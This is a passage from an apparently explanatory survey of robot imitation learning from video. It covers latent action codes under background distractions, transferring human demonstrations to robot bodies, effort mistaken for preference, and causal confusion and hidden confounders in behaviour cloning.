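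Collecting more video may not help. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) describes a screen showing an N × N grid of identical mazes, where the learner controls one and other players move through the rest. Without action labels, nothing in the video distinguishes the learner's maze, so a summary of the scene has to include every maze. In a three-by-three grid where each maze has 10 possible positions, the learner must tell apart 10⁹ situations, compared with 10 if it knew which maze was its own. A few labelled steps would show which maze it controls.

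Misra and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that learning from video can be exponentially harder than learning from action-labelled recordings. In the hard cases, a learner that relies on any compact summary learned from video alone can end up with a poor policy, no matter how much video it had or how long it practises afterwards. They write that the bound applies to latent action methods in general, but they expect such methods to do well where the player's action accounts for most of the change on screen, as in many 3D games. They also prove that some ways of learning from video work efficiently when there is no exogenous change.

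### Testing with deliberate distractions

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage using the Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark that places simulated bodies in front of moving videos, shakes the camera and changes the bodies' colours. The team recorded expert controllers for a running cheetah, a running two-legged walker, a hopper and a walking humanoid, with 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. They used 60 background videos and made the distractions as strong as they could while a policy cloned from the true actions still performed well, so that any failure would come from the latent actions rather than from an impossible task.

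They judged each code by how accurately a simple linear formula could recover the true action from it. LAPO's codes did poorly on the distracting videos, and a set of changes called LAOM reduced the error eightfold. One change had the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart, which halved the error by itself. Another enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, for a further 2.5-fold improvement. LAOM also predicts a compact summary of the next frame instead of every pixel, and trains on shifted and rotated copies of the images.

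Performance on the tasks at most doubled, and a large gap remained between results with and without distractions. The linear test shows only whether the code contains the action. A code of 8,192 numbers can also hold much of the background video, and the cloned policy then has to predict everything in the code. Nikulin and colleagues think this wastes the policy's capacity and encourages it to learn accidental correlations. A smaller code would avoid that, but without labels it tended to lose the action. LAPO's original reason for using a small code therefore fails when the background moves, because the code may keep the background instead of the action.

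Using the labels sooner helped most. The decoder needs some labelled steps anyway, so the team also used them while learning the codes, by requiring a linear formula to recover the true action from z. Labels for about 2.5% of the data raised performance by a factor of about 4.2 on average, to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is the performance of a policy cloned from all the true actions. This beat an ordinary inverse model with the same labels, which performed less well on backgrounds that were not in its training data. The labels also made small codes practical. Cutting the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with the labels and by 63% without them.

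"Almost no labels" therefore covers a wide range. LAPO needed about 200 labelled steps on clean game video, while 2.5% of this data is 128 runs, or 128,000 steps. Those 128,000 steps also came from the same bodies, with the same kinds of distraction, as the unlabelled video. When the labels came from a body that did not appear in the unlabelled video, the result was no better than cloning from the labels alone. Nobody can recover the true muscle commands for videos already on the web, although Nikulin and colleagues suggest hand tracking might serve as a substitute in first-person footage.

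The team also used labels to tune its latent action methods, by checking the codes against the true actions. A developer with only web video could not do this. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) compares several approaches and finds that indirect measures of code quality can weed out bad models but cannot reliably rank good ones. It also finds that LAPO remains a strong baseline.

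### Keeping the background out

Other remedies replace action labels with another hint about which changes matter, but all of them still need a few labels at the end to turn codes into commands.

| Remedy | What it needs besides ordinary video | Action labels while learning the codes? |
|---|---|---|
| Action supervision | Recorded actions for a small share of the video | Yes |
| Object-centric codes | A model that divides scenes into objects | A few, to choose the relevant object |
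| Segmentation | A box drawn around the demonstrator | No |
| Optical flow | A model that estimates how pixels move | No |
| Several viewpoints | Simultaneous recordings from different cameras | No |
| Pretrained visual features | An image model trained on other pictures | No |

Object-centric methods divide the scene into "slots", each of which describes one object or region. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) uses a few labelled runs to find the slot that best predicts the true action, then trains LAPO on that slot alone. On average, this closed about half the gap between LAPO's results on distracting and clean video. The slots did not always correspond to single objects. In a simulated robot workshop, the model put the arm, the hammer and the ball in one slot, apparently because the recordings varied too little for it to separate them.

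Segmentation marks the demonstrator's pixels directly. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), Fechner, Adnan and colleagues draw a box around the moving body in the first frame, and an existing segmentation model, SAM 2.1, traces its outline through the rest of the video. Only the forward model's errors inside the outline count, so encoding the scenery doesn't reduce the measured error. Even when the outlines were shrunk or expanded by up to three pixels, the codes were still better than those of the other label-free methods in the test.

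Optical flow describes how each part of an image moves from one frame to the next. A code that must predict flow needs less information about colours and textures, but a passer-by or a shaking camera also produces flow. LAOF, one such method, also uses segmentation to focus on the relevant movement.

With several cameras, a model can infer the code from one view and use it to rebuild the next frame in another. Lee and colleagues show that, in the linear case and with suitably scaled data, this keeps changes shared by both views and suppresses those found in only one. This method should remove the shake of a single camera, but presumably not a passer-by who appears in both views. However, most web videos have only one viewpoint.

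Pretrained features reduce the effect of the background. Lee and colleagues write the average size of the exogenous change as the chance that the exogenous state changes, multiplied by how much such a change alters the observation. The chance of a change depends on the video, but its effect on the observation depends on how the model represents the video. Features from DINOv2, an image model that often picks out objects, are less sensitive to background changes than raw pixels are.

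On real robot video, Lee and colleagues compared how well the movement of the robot's hand could be recovered from different methods' codes. They measured error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. Plain training scored 0.42, prediction across two versions of the robot 0.36, and DINOv2 features 0.32. With action labels, the error fell to 0.12. No method recovered the hand's rotation or the opening and closing of the gripper better than guessing, so even the best codes did not show when the robot grasped something.

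Fechner and colleagues compared most of these approaches. On the Distracting Control Suite, where the expert scores 1, LAPO scored 0.08, segmentation 0.36 and action supervision 0.57. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, segmentation scored 0.83, slightly above action supervision at 0.78, and LAPO scored 0.64. Object slots also scored 0.83 on those tasks, but only 0.05 on the Control Suite, below plain LAPO, whereas Klepach and colleagues had found a clear benefit under similar distractions. Optical flow also had mixed results, more than tripling the score in Lee and colleagues' cheetah test but making little difference in Fechner and colleagues' comparison. Segmentation looks like the most promising substitute for labels so far, but only its own developers have tested it, and only on artificial distractions.

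### Latent actions and intent

Even if one of these remedies worked perfectly, so that every code matched one command, the codes would be only as informative as recorded actions. They would show that the person in the kitchen pulled the cupboard handle, but not whether the person wanted a mug or was checking for mice. A policy cloned from the codes would average over the demonstrators' goals, as OpenAI's Minecraft policy did.

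Codes can also contain less information than a log of key presses. Training depends only on predicting the next frame, so two commands with the same visible effect, such as two keys that scroll a page, can share a code. The decoder's guess at the key then depends on the labellers' habits, as an ordinary inverse model's does. A command that changes nothing on screen may not need its own code, and pausing to think looks much the same on screen as simply stopping.

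Zhang and colleagues' finding about skilled demonstrators raises another problem. Habits are good evidence of what people want. Someone who walks past the mug on the drying rack every morning probably has a reason. But the forward model can learn to predict habits without the code, which then records mainly departures from them. To infer a goal, a learner would need to know what the person regularly does in each scene, and the codes alone may not show that.

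The changes that these methods try to remove can also matter. Lee and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's actions do not depend on the exogenous state. Misra and colleagues make a similar assumption, pointing out that a player is unlikely to turn left because leaves moved in the background. That is reasonable for leaves, but if someone on the pavement starts to run because a bus has pulled up behind them, their action depends on something exogenous, since they did not cause the bus to move. A code that leaves out the bus may describe the runner's movements more accurately, but a learner needs information about the bus to predict where the runner is going.

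## What if the learner has a different body?

A Minecraft agent has the same keys and mouse as the players it learns from, so it can repeat any action it has a label for. A robot that learns from a video of someone opening a jar couldn't repeat the person's actions even with a perfect record of their muscle commands, because it has no muscles. Someone has to decide which of the robot's movements count as doing the same thing, and roboticists call this the correspondence problem.

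A person and a robot can differ in most of the ways that matter for handling a jar. A hand has five fingers and soft skin, while a common robot gripper has two flat jaws. The robot's arm may be too short to reach the shelf, its wrist may turn much further than a human wrist can, and its motors may be stronger or weaker than human fingers. The robot's camera also shows metal jaws where the video showed a hand.

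### Three ways to copy someone opening a jar

Suppose the person holds the jar against their chest with the left hand and turns the lid with the right in four short twists, regripping between twists.

A robot could match the movements by moving its own hands through the same positions at the same times. That might work for a humanoid robot with fingers, but a one-armed robot has no left hand to hold the jar and no chest to brace it against.

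The robot could instead match the effects on objects. The lid has to turn anticlockwise relative to the jar and then come away, and the robot can do that in any way that works. It might clamp the jar and turn the lid in one long twist. But if it copies everything that happened to the jar, it will also lift the jar to chest height, which only the human needed to do.

The robot could instead match the person's goal. If the person wanted an open jar, the robot could use a jar opener. If they wanted jam, it could fetch a jar that is already open. This option gives the robot the most freedom but requires the most guesswork, because the person may have opened the jar for another reason, such as to check for mould.

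Researchers make the same choice when they decide what counts as success. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA project, scored robots on unscrewing bottle caps. It gave half of the marks for unscrewing the cap with at least three continuous rotations, and only a fifth for getting it off the bottle. A robot that opened the bottle some other way would have lost half the marks even though it reached the goal.

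### Fitting a robot hand to a human one

Retargeting converts the pose of a human hand into joint angles for a robot. Software first estimates the three-dimensional positions x_i of points on the person's hand, such as the knuckles and fingertips. It then looks for the joint angles q that bring the matching points on the robot, f_i(q), as close to them as possible. A simple version minimises

Σ_i ‖f_i(q) − x_i‖²

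while keeping every joint within its limits. There is seldom an exact solution. If a gripper opens to 8 cm and the lid is 9 cm wide, the closest fit may be a fully open gripper that cannot go round the lid.

Zheng and colleagues retargeted the hand movements in 20,854 hours of first-person video. They tracked 21 points on each hand, fitted them to a robot hand with 22 independent joint movements, and trained a model to predict the resulting angles. The model also predicted how the wrist moved relative to its starting position, which cancels out the motion of the head-mounted camera. The joint angles and wrist movements used for training are estimates of actions, so they are another kind of pseudo-label.

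The amount of detail in the estimates made a large difference. When the estimates included only wrist movement, robots often gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. Adding fingertip positions helped on some tasks, but small errors in them could produce implausible finger postures. Joint angles for the whole hand gave the most consistent results.

Retargeting tends to fail at the moment of contact. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* replayed retargeted movements in simulated copies of real scenes, without letting the robot correct itself, and 34.8% of 66 attempts succeeded. The robot's hand usually arrived near the object and then failed to hold it. The paper adds that retargeting copies posture alone, so a robot with flawlessly converted joint angles still wouldn't know how hard to squeeze.

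Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*, found a similar pattern in a method trained only on human data, using the positions of points on people's hands. The method did well at pushing a cube and closing a drawer, which need no grasp, but did much worse at picking up a cube, opening a lid and placing a bowl.

### Putting a robot into the video

Another approach, virtual try-on, changes the video so that a robot appears to do the task. It is named after software that shows shoppers wearing clothes they haven't bought. The method selects frames in which the person's hands slow down, blanks out the arms, and uses an image model to paint in a robot in roughly the same pose. A video model then generates the frames in between, and an inverse dynamics model estimates the robot's commands. The image and video models learn from robot footage alone, so the method doesn't require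 videos of a person and a robot doing the same task in the same way.

In the replay test, commands obtained this way succeeded 69.7% of the time, twice the rate for retargeting. The researchers attribute this to the painted robot grasping objects the way real robots do in the training footage. The method uses the human hand only as a rough guide to position and motion, so it doesn't have to copy the human grip.

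The team then trained policies for two robots, each with two arms and fingered hands, on eleven tabletop tasks. They filmed 50 videos of people doing each task. For four pick-and-place tasks, they also operated each robot by remote control to record 50 demonstrations. For the other seven, which included pouring, brushing and moving a box with both hands, the team had no robot demonstrations.

Policies trained only on the remote-controlled demonstrations succeeded in 2.1% of attempts at those seven tasks. Adding the converted videos raised this to 60.0%. Two earlier methods, one that masks out the human arm and one that draws a robot over it, stayed below 10%. The remote-controlled demonstrations all used a single arm, yet the policies completed 63% of two-handed attempts on one robot and 29% on the other. Filming a person took about a fifth as long as steering a robot through the task.

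### Predicting how the scene will move

A turning lid moves in the same way whoever turns it. Collins, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *FLOMO*, use this by training a model to predict movement in the scene. They place a grid of 4,096 points on the first frame of a short clip and track each point in three dimensions. For the point at grid position (u, v), the model predicts the displacement after i frames,

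F_i(u, v) = p_i(u, v) − p_0(u, v),

where p_i is the point's position at frame i. All positions are relative to the camera's location in the first frame, so a turn of the head doesn't look like movement in the kitchen. Human clips train only this prediction. Robot recordings train it together with the robot's commands, which teaches the model which commands go with which movements. Some of the points lie on the hand or gripper, so the method matches a mixture of effects and movements.

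Collins and colleagues trained a robot on about 82 hours of human video and 14 hours of robot recordings. They then tested it on three tasks that were not in the robot recordings: closing a cabinet, pulling a string and putting a highlighter in a bowl. It succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, while a version trained without the human video succeeded in 1 of 15. That version could often begin a task. For example, it took hold of the string in four of five attempts but pulled it to the mark only once. The researchers searched the text that accompanied the robot recordings and found no mention of cabinets, strings or markers, so the robot probably learned the missing movements from the human video. The human video fairly clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the version without it had only five attempts per task.

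The model also had less to learn when predicting displacement than when predicting whole frames. On three tasks that the robot recordings did cover, the robot succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 40% for a version that predicted future video. But as Collins and colleagues acknowledge, different actions can produce the same scene motion, so correctly predicting how the lid will turn doesn't guarantee a correct command.

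Spiridonov, Zaech and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Robot Manipulation beyond Action Labeled Data*, track 200 points on the hand or gripper itself, which is closer to matching movements. Their model, MotoVLA, first learns to predict where those points will go, using human and robot video without action labels. It then learns commands from labelled robot recordings. On four simulated tasks it succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a similar model trained only on the labelled recordings.

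A version given only the robot video already reached 65.6%, so the human video accounted for little of that gain. But adding the human clips changed the results on some tasks a lot. It raised the success rate for stacking blocks, which was common in those clips, from 12.5% to 47.9%, and lowered the rate for putting a carrot on a plate from 75.0% to 54.1%. On a real robot, the largest gains again came on tasks that people had demonstrated, such as pushing a button. For tasks that appeared in none of the training video, the version without human clips did best.

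### Codes that two bodies can share

A third approach is to find a description of an action that fits any body. Around 2017, early work on third-person imitation trained a learner to use only visual features that didn't reveal the viewpoint. XIRL (2021) aligned videos of different bodies doing the same task so that frames at the same stage of progress received similar codes, then used closeness to the finish as a reward.

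Latent actions could serve as shared codes, and the LAPA result with videos of human hands suggests that they sometimes do. But they can also store what the body looks like, so "hand moves left" and "gripper moves left" may get different codes. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Action Intent as a Bridge*, use words to align these codes. They describe every clip using a list of eight terms: six directions of movement, plus "grasp" and "release". For human video, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the description and human annotators correct it. For robot recordings, a simple rule picks the direction in which the robot's hand moved furthest.

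Training then has two steps. In the first, the model predicts a later frame from the current one, the description and a scene code. Since the description already covers the main movement, the scene code mostly picks up the rest, such as lighting and background. The second step keeps the scene code fixed and removes the description. A second code has to supply the missing information, so it comes to represent movement. A decoder trained for a specific robot converts this second code into commands.

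Four real tasks depended on directions, such as moving the lemon on the right backwards. In 20 attempts at each, the robot succeeded 85.0% of the time when its training included human video and 73.8% when it didn't. Adding the same video raised the success rate of UniVLA, an earlier shared-code method, from 60.0% to 65.0%.

Xia and colleagues call their descriptions "action intents", but "move forward, grasp" describes what a hand does and does not specify what the person wants. The list also has no term for twisting, so to open a jar, the robot would have to rely on the learned code for the most important part of the movement.

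*LUCID* (Gupta and Shi, 2026) separates the task from the body more completely. One model learns from unstructured human video to predict what should happen next in the scene. A second, trained in simulation for a particular robot, controls that robot to make it happen. The first model can guide both a many-fingered hand and a two-jawed gripper, because they need different controllers but can share a prediction, such as that a lid will turn. Here too, "intent" covers only what should happen in the next few moments, not why someone wants the lid off.

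### How well robots learn from people

More human video helps, at least up to the largest amounts tried. Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of it, then on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, including sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average task completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 with more video and showed no sign of levelling off. The model's error in predicting human hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled, and this error predicted the robot's performance well.

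Those robots still needed demonstrations of their own, typically 100 per task. To reduce that number, the team added a middle stage of training with 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, made with matching cameras on similar tabletop tasks. After that, one robot demonstration and 100 human ones were enough for an 88% success rate at folding a shirt. The rate was 55% for unscrewing water bottles, with one robot demonstration for each of three bottles. Models trained without the large collection of human video, or without the middle stage, failed at both tasks.

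Robot data seems to make human video more useful. In a December 2025 study from Physical Intelligence, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues varied the amount and diversity of robot data in a model's early training. They then added human video of four kinds of situation missing from the robot data. The video improved performance only when the earlier robot data had been large and varied enough. This may be because a model trained on many robots and settings has already learned to treat different-looking arms as doing the same thing. The result counts against the hope that a robot could learn from web video alone.

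These methods are hard to compare because their developers used different robots, tasks and footage. Gu and colleagues built a benchmark, RoboReel, to test several of them under the same conditions. Six people recorded 2,000 demonstrations of ten tabletop tasks, and the researchers made a simulated copy of the table and objects for a robot arm to use. The strongest models were two versions of π0.5, a large, extensively pretrained robot policy, which the researchers adapted to take frames from a human video as instructions. The better version closed a drawer and pushed a cube in every attempt on an uncluttered table.

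Performance dropped sharply on longer tasks. No model succeeded more than 25% of the time at stacking three cups, emptying a basket, putting toys in a basket, or putting a toy in a drawer and shutting it. One failed step ruins the whole attempt, so errors accumulate as they do in ordinary cloning. The same model's success at pushing the cube also fell from 100% to 32% when unrelated objects appeared on the table only at test time. On a real robot, the models' relative performance was similar to that in simulation, but this check covered only two models and three tasks.

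Models that first turned the video into a written instruction generally did worse than those that used the frames directly. An instruction such as "stack the cups" gives the goal but leaves out the movements, so this result suggests that current robots still benefit from seeing how a person does something. As of late 2026, robots can learn short, simple skills from human video and some robot data, but they remain unreliable at tasks that require several steps or a precise grip.

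### When effort looks like preference

A different body also makes it harder to work out what the demonstrator wants. People choose actions partly because they are easy for a human body, or for their own body in particular. When a person avoids something because it takes effort, a learner that overlooks the effort will take this as a sign that they dislike the thing itself.

Suppose someone with arthritis is choosing between two jams. They like the jam in the jar more, but the lid is stiff. The other jam comes in a squeezy bottle. Say the jam in the jar is worth 5 points to them, minus 3 for effort, and the jam in the bottle is worth 4, minus 1 for effort. The jar comes to 2 and the bottle to 3, so they take the bottle.

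Let V stand for how much the person likes each jam. Their choice shows that

V_bottle − 1 > V_jar − 3,

which means only that V_jar is less than V_bottle + 2. They might like the jam in the jar better by anything up to 2 points and still reach for the bottle. A learner that assumes both are equally easy to open would conclude that V_jar is less than V_bottle, which is false. A robot with a strong grip would then bring the bottle every morning, although the person would rather have the jar now that someone else can open it. More footage of the same breakfasts would only make the robot more confident.

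Matching goals instead of movements doesn't remove the error. The robot in this example looked only at which jam the person ate, not at their grip or posture, but their hands also influenced that choice.

The robot could make the opposite mistake if it judged effort by its own body. Stairs might be almost impossible for a robot on wheels. If it assumed the same about people, it would take a trip upstairs for a jumper as evidence that the person desperately wanted it. The relevant effort is the demonstrator's, and it varies with height, strength, age and injury, much of which a camera can't show.

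A helpful robot also shouldn't always discount effort. Whether it should depends on why things are where they are and who will reach for them next. Someone with a sore shoulder, for example, may keep their jars at waist height. A robot that tidies the kitchen should leave the jars there if the person will go on fetching them, but the top shelf may be fine if the robot will do the fetching.

There is some direct evidence that human bodily habits carry over into robots. In the virtual try-on experiments, people moved about 1.25 times as fast as the remote-controlled robot, and policies trained on the converted videos picked up the faster pace. Slowing the videos to the robot's usual speed raised success on the four pick-and-place tasks from 75.9% to 85.7%, so the human pace was evidently too fast for that robot. A learner that infers what people want might also conclude from the pace that the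 demonstrators were in a hurry.

In *Learning Human-Intention Priors from Large-Scale Human Demonstrations for Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep such habits. One part of their system predicts where the hand should go, a second models how a human hand would move there, and a third issues the robot's commands. They call the second part the "intention expert" and write that its internal states encode "human motor preferences". Adding it raised average success on four simulated tasks from 52.1% to 62.7%, so human ways of moving can be useful to a robot. But a preference for a comfortable grip is a fact about hands, and the name "intention expert" makes it easy to confuse that preference with what the person was trying to achieve.

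None of these teams tested whether a learner mistakes physical difficulty for preference. Such a test could compare people who want the same thing but find different actions hard. It could also compare one person's choices between a jar and a bottle on days when the jar's lid is stiff and days when the jar is already open. If the person takes the bottle only when the lid is stiff, the lid is the reason for that choice.

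## Why does a learner mistake the cause of an action?

The test with the stiff lid works because someone changes the lid and checks whether the person's choice changes too. A cloned policy learns from recordings in which nobody made changes as a test. It relies on whatever predicts the demonstrator's actions, and some of the best predictors don't influence those actions. Relying on such predictors is called causal confusion, and it can arise even when the learner has the demonstrator's exact commands and the same body.

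### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two policies are trained to drive from the same recordings. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

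A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows why the learner makes this mistake. Arrows run from the previous scene and the previous action to the present scene. A pedestrian is in the road now because she was stepping into it a moment ago, and the brake light is on because the driver was already braking. Only some features of the present scene cause the driver's present action, so the graph has an arrow to that action from the pedestrian but not from the light. The light is still correlated with braking because both depend on what was happening a moment earlier. Statisticians call such a shared cause a confounder.

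Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes once for 50 consecutive frames, and the brake light lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is 99.8% accurate. A rule based on pedestrians might be 99% accurate, because people are hard to spot at a distance. Training that minimises prediction error will therefore favour the rule based on the light.

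Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, because the driver's foot controls the light in those too. Once the policy is driving, its own actions control the light. The light is off when the car sets out, so the policy doesn't brake and the light stays off. More footage corrects the mistake only slowly, because just two frames in every thousand contradict the bad rule.

### Seeing the light and switching it on

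In the recording, the driver brakes in 49 of the 50 frames with the light on, so p(brake | light on) is 98%. The quantity p(brake | do(light on)) is how often the driver would brake if somebody else switched the light on. If a mechanic rewired the bulb to stay lit, the driver would presumably still brake in 50 of 1,000 frames, or 5%.

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a farmer's sprinkler to explain the distinction between observing a variable and setting it. In the farmer's records, the time the sprinkler ran is also a clue to the season, and so to how much rain fell on the pavement. If the farmer sets the sprinkler by hand, its running time is no longer a clue to the season. The do() operation represents this change in the causal graph by deleting the arrows into the sprinkler and keeping the arrows out of it.

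A policy's actions affect what it observes later, so it needs interventional probabilities, which describe how the demonstrator would act if an outside change were made to the observations. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can get all of these probabilities right only if it has identified the true causes of the demonstrator's actions.

### More information, worse driving

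To produce the error on purpose, de Haan and colleagues gave policies the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. They used five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning. The previous action was given as a number in the first two tasks and as a small symbol on the screen in the games. For comparison, the researchers trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but replaced the number with random noise and left out the symbol.

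All the policies predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. Policies that weren't given the previous action as an input approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that were given it needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had lower prediction error but also a lower score.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Each policy received an overhead view of the scene, and one version also received the car's past positions.

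| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the driver better but drove worse on every measure. The collision counts varied a lot, so the agreement between the measures is more convincing than any single row. The table doesn't show which clue the policy misused, but a car's past positions reveal what the driver was just doing, and a policy can score well on prediction by repeating it. The next section covers this copycat problem.

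### Choosing among possible causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts by training one network that can act on any possible set of causes. Each of the n input features may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. At each training step, the method draws a random list G of ones and zeros, sets the features marked zero to zero, and gives the network both the resulting features and G. The policy is written f(X ⊙ G, G), where X is the list of features and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The trained network can then act as if the light mattered or as if it didn't, depending on G.

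The learner then has two ways to choose a G. It can ask the demonstrator what they would do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, or it can try out different policies and compare their total scores. With 30 features there are more than a billion candidate Gs, so the method estimates a separate weight for each feature and tries the more promising combinations more often.

On MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen trial runs brought the score close to that of a policy that had never seen the previous action, and the method identified the true causes. Asking the demonstrator questions also helped, and the method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar scores. On the Atari games, where each screen was first compressed into 30 or 50 numbers, trial runs removed the harm from seeing the previous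 action in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but questions didn't help.

The method works best if each input number describes one thing. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed several features, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions. Video makes the search for causes harder because it can yield too many numbers to check every combination. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds such a search into a robot policy whose image encoder outputs 153,600 numbers.

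Trial runs also need a score, so somebody must first decide what counts as good driving, which a learner trying to infer a goal doesn't know.

Recordings alone may not be enough to find the causes. In a standard statistical test, a feature counts as a cause if it still helps predict the action once the learner knows the previous state and action. De Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar. By themselves, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the irrelevant feature carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would have ruled out all three features as causes. The figures fell because the car's physics has no randomness, so the previous state and action determine where the car is now.

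A milder intervention is to choose where each demonstration starts. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state at random and keeps a feature only if some part of that state correlates with both the feature and the demonstrator's later actions. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this method never removes a true cause, though it may keep a false one. The experiments covered only two simple simulated systems, and researchers can't choose the starting state of an existing online video.

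### When the demonstrator knows more

A learner can also go wrong because it sees too little, rather than too much as in the brake light example. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns while the learner has only the pictures. Covering part of the picture cannot help here, because the sound the driver reacted to is not in it.

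Suppose a building has two doors, A and B, and every morning a porter tells the demonstrator which one to use that day. The correct door opens on only 75% of tries because its lock sticks. The other door opens on 25% of tries, when someone happens to be coming out. The demonstrator makes several trips a day and tries the correct door on 90% of them. A camera records which door the demonstrator tries and whether it opens, but not what the porter said.

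Over many days, the demonstrator uses each door equally often. A learner that used only these totals might infer that the demonstrator doesn't care which door they use, even though they want the correct one every time.

Now the learner has to get in, without a word from the porter. It has no reason to prefer either door, so it picks A at random, and A doesn't open. If the demonstrator had made that choice, the relative probabilities would be

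A correct: 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225

B correct: 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075

which makes A correct with probability 0.225 / 0.300, or 75%. This is sound reasoning about the demonstrator, since a well-informed person's choice of A is strong evidence for A. But the learner chose at random, so its choice is evidence of nothing, and the factors 0.9 and 0.1 have to go. That leaves 0.25 against 0.75, and the probability that A is correct is only 25%.

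If the learner tries door A again and it fails to open again, the mistaken calculation gives 90% and the correct one gives 10%. The mistaken calculation treats the learner's own choices as the demonstrator's, so each failed attempt makes the learner more confident in that door.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and analyse it with a similar puzzle about two boxes. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. When the demonstrator acts, the right update is

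p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a),

and when the learner acts, it is

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) p(o | θ, a).

If a cloned policy learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the history as well as possible, its predictions will match the first formula, because the demonstrator took every action in the training data. The policy doesn't calculate either formula explicitly.

Ortega and colleagues simulated the difference with five slot machines and a demonstrator who knew the best one and chose it 60% of the time. Over 20 rounds, a learner that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. A learner that used the second formula was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

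### When more history helps

A longer history can reveal the hidden fact if the fact stays the same for long enough and affects what the learner sees. For example, the correct door stays correct all day, and it opens more often. But a single blast of a horn may leave no trace in later frames, and then a longer history won't reveal it.

The learner also has to interpret that history correctly. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran 2,000 rounds of a similar five-way choice with many combinations of demonstrator error and unreliable feedback. A learner that did not treat its own choices as evidence eventually matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback carried any information. A learner that made the cloning mistake matched the demonstrator under some conditions, but a slight change in those conditions could make it repeat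 its first choice indefinitely and be right only one time in five.

Skilled demonstrators can make this problem worse. In the door example, the demonstrator chooses the correct door 90% of the time, so each time A fails, the mistaken learner multiplies its odds on A by (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 3. If the demonstrator were right only 60% of the time, the factor would be (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 0.5, and the learner would soon try B. Swamy and colleagues also found that cloning coped with a wider range of feedback when the demonstrator made more mistakes.

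Another experiment used simulated running robots that had to reach a target speed known only to the demonstrator. One robot could sense whether it was above or below the target, and the other learned the target after 200 steps. A cloned policy performed worse on average when given the last five steps of history than when given only the present. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, because the demonstrator corrected it in situations that its own actions had produced.

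In the theory, an interactive learner's average long-run shortfall depends on the errors it still makes after a long time. The guarantee for cloning depends on the sum of all its errors, including the early ones, and Swamy and colleagues prove that cloning can do no better than this guarantee on some problems.

Demonstrations alone don't solve the problem in general, even if they include every possible sequence of events. Suppose the learner picks B while practising on a recording from a day when the porter said "A". The recording doesn't show what the demonstrator would have done after B. Another recording might begin with B, but perhaps because the porter said "B" that day. Ortega and colleagues write that ["imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions"], and conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what the hidden facts might be.

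The hidden fact can also be the demonstrator's own aim. For example, the Minecraft clone keeps chopping at a tree because it happened to start. This may be harmless, since the clone had no aim to be wrong about. Committing to a random choice does more damage when the right choice depends on a fact about the world, such as which door is locked.

A policy that lacks information can also seem to perform well until conditions change. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), ordinary imitation methods fell to nearly 0% success when the distribution of a hidden factor shifted after training. Versions that used causal analysis to select their inputs kept much more of their performance, although one of them also scored 0% in mazes with a simulated humanoid.

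### Robots that follow the background

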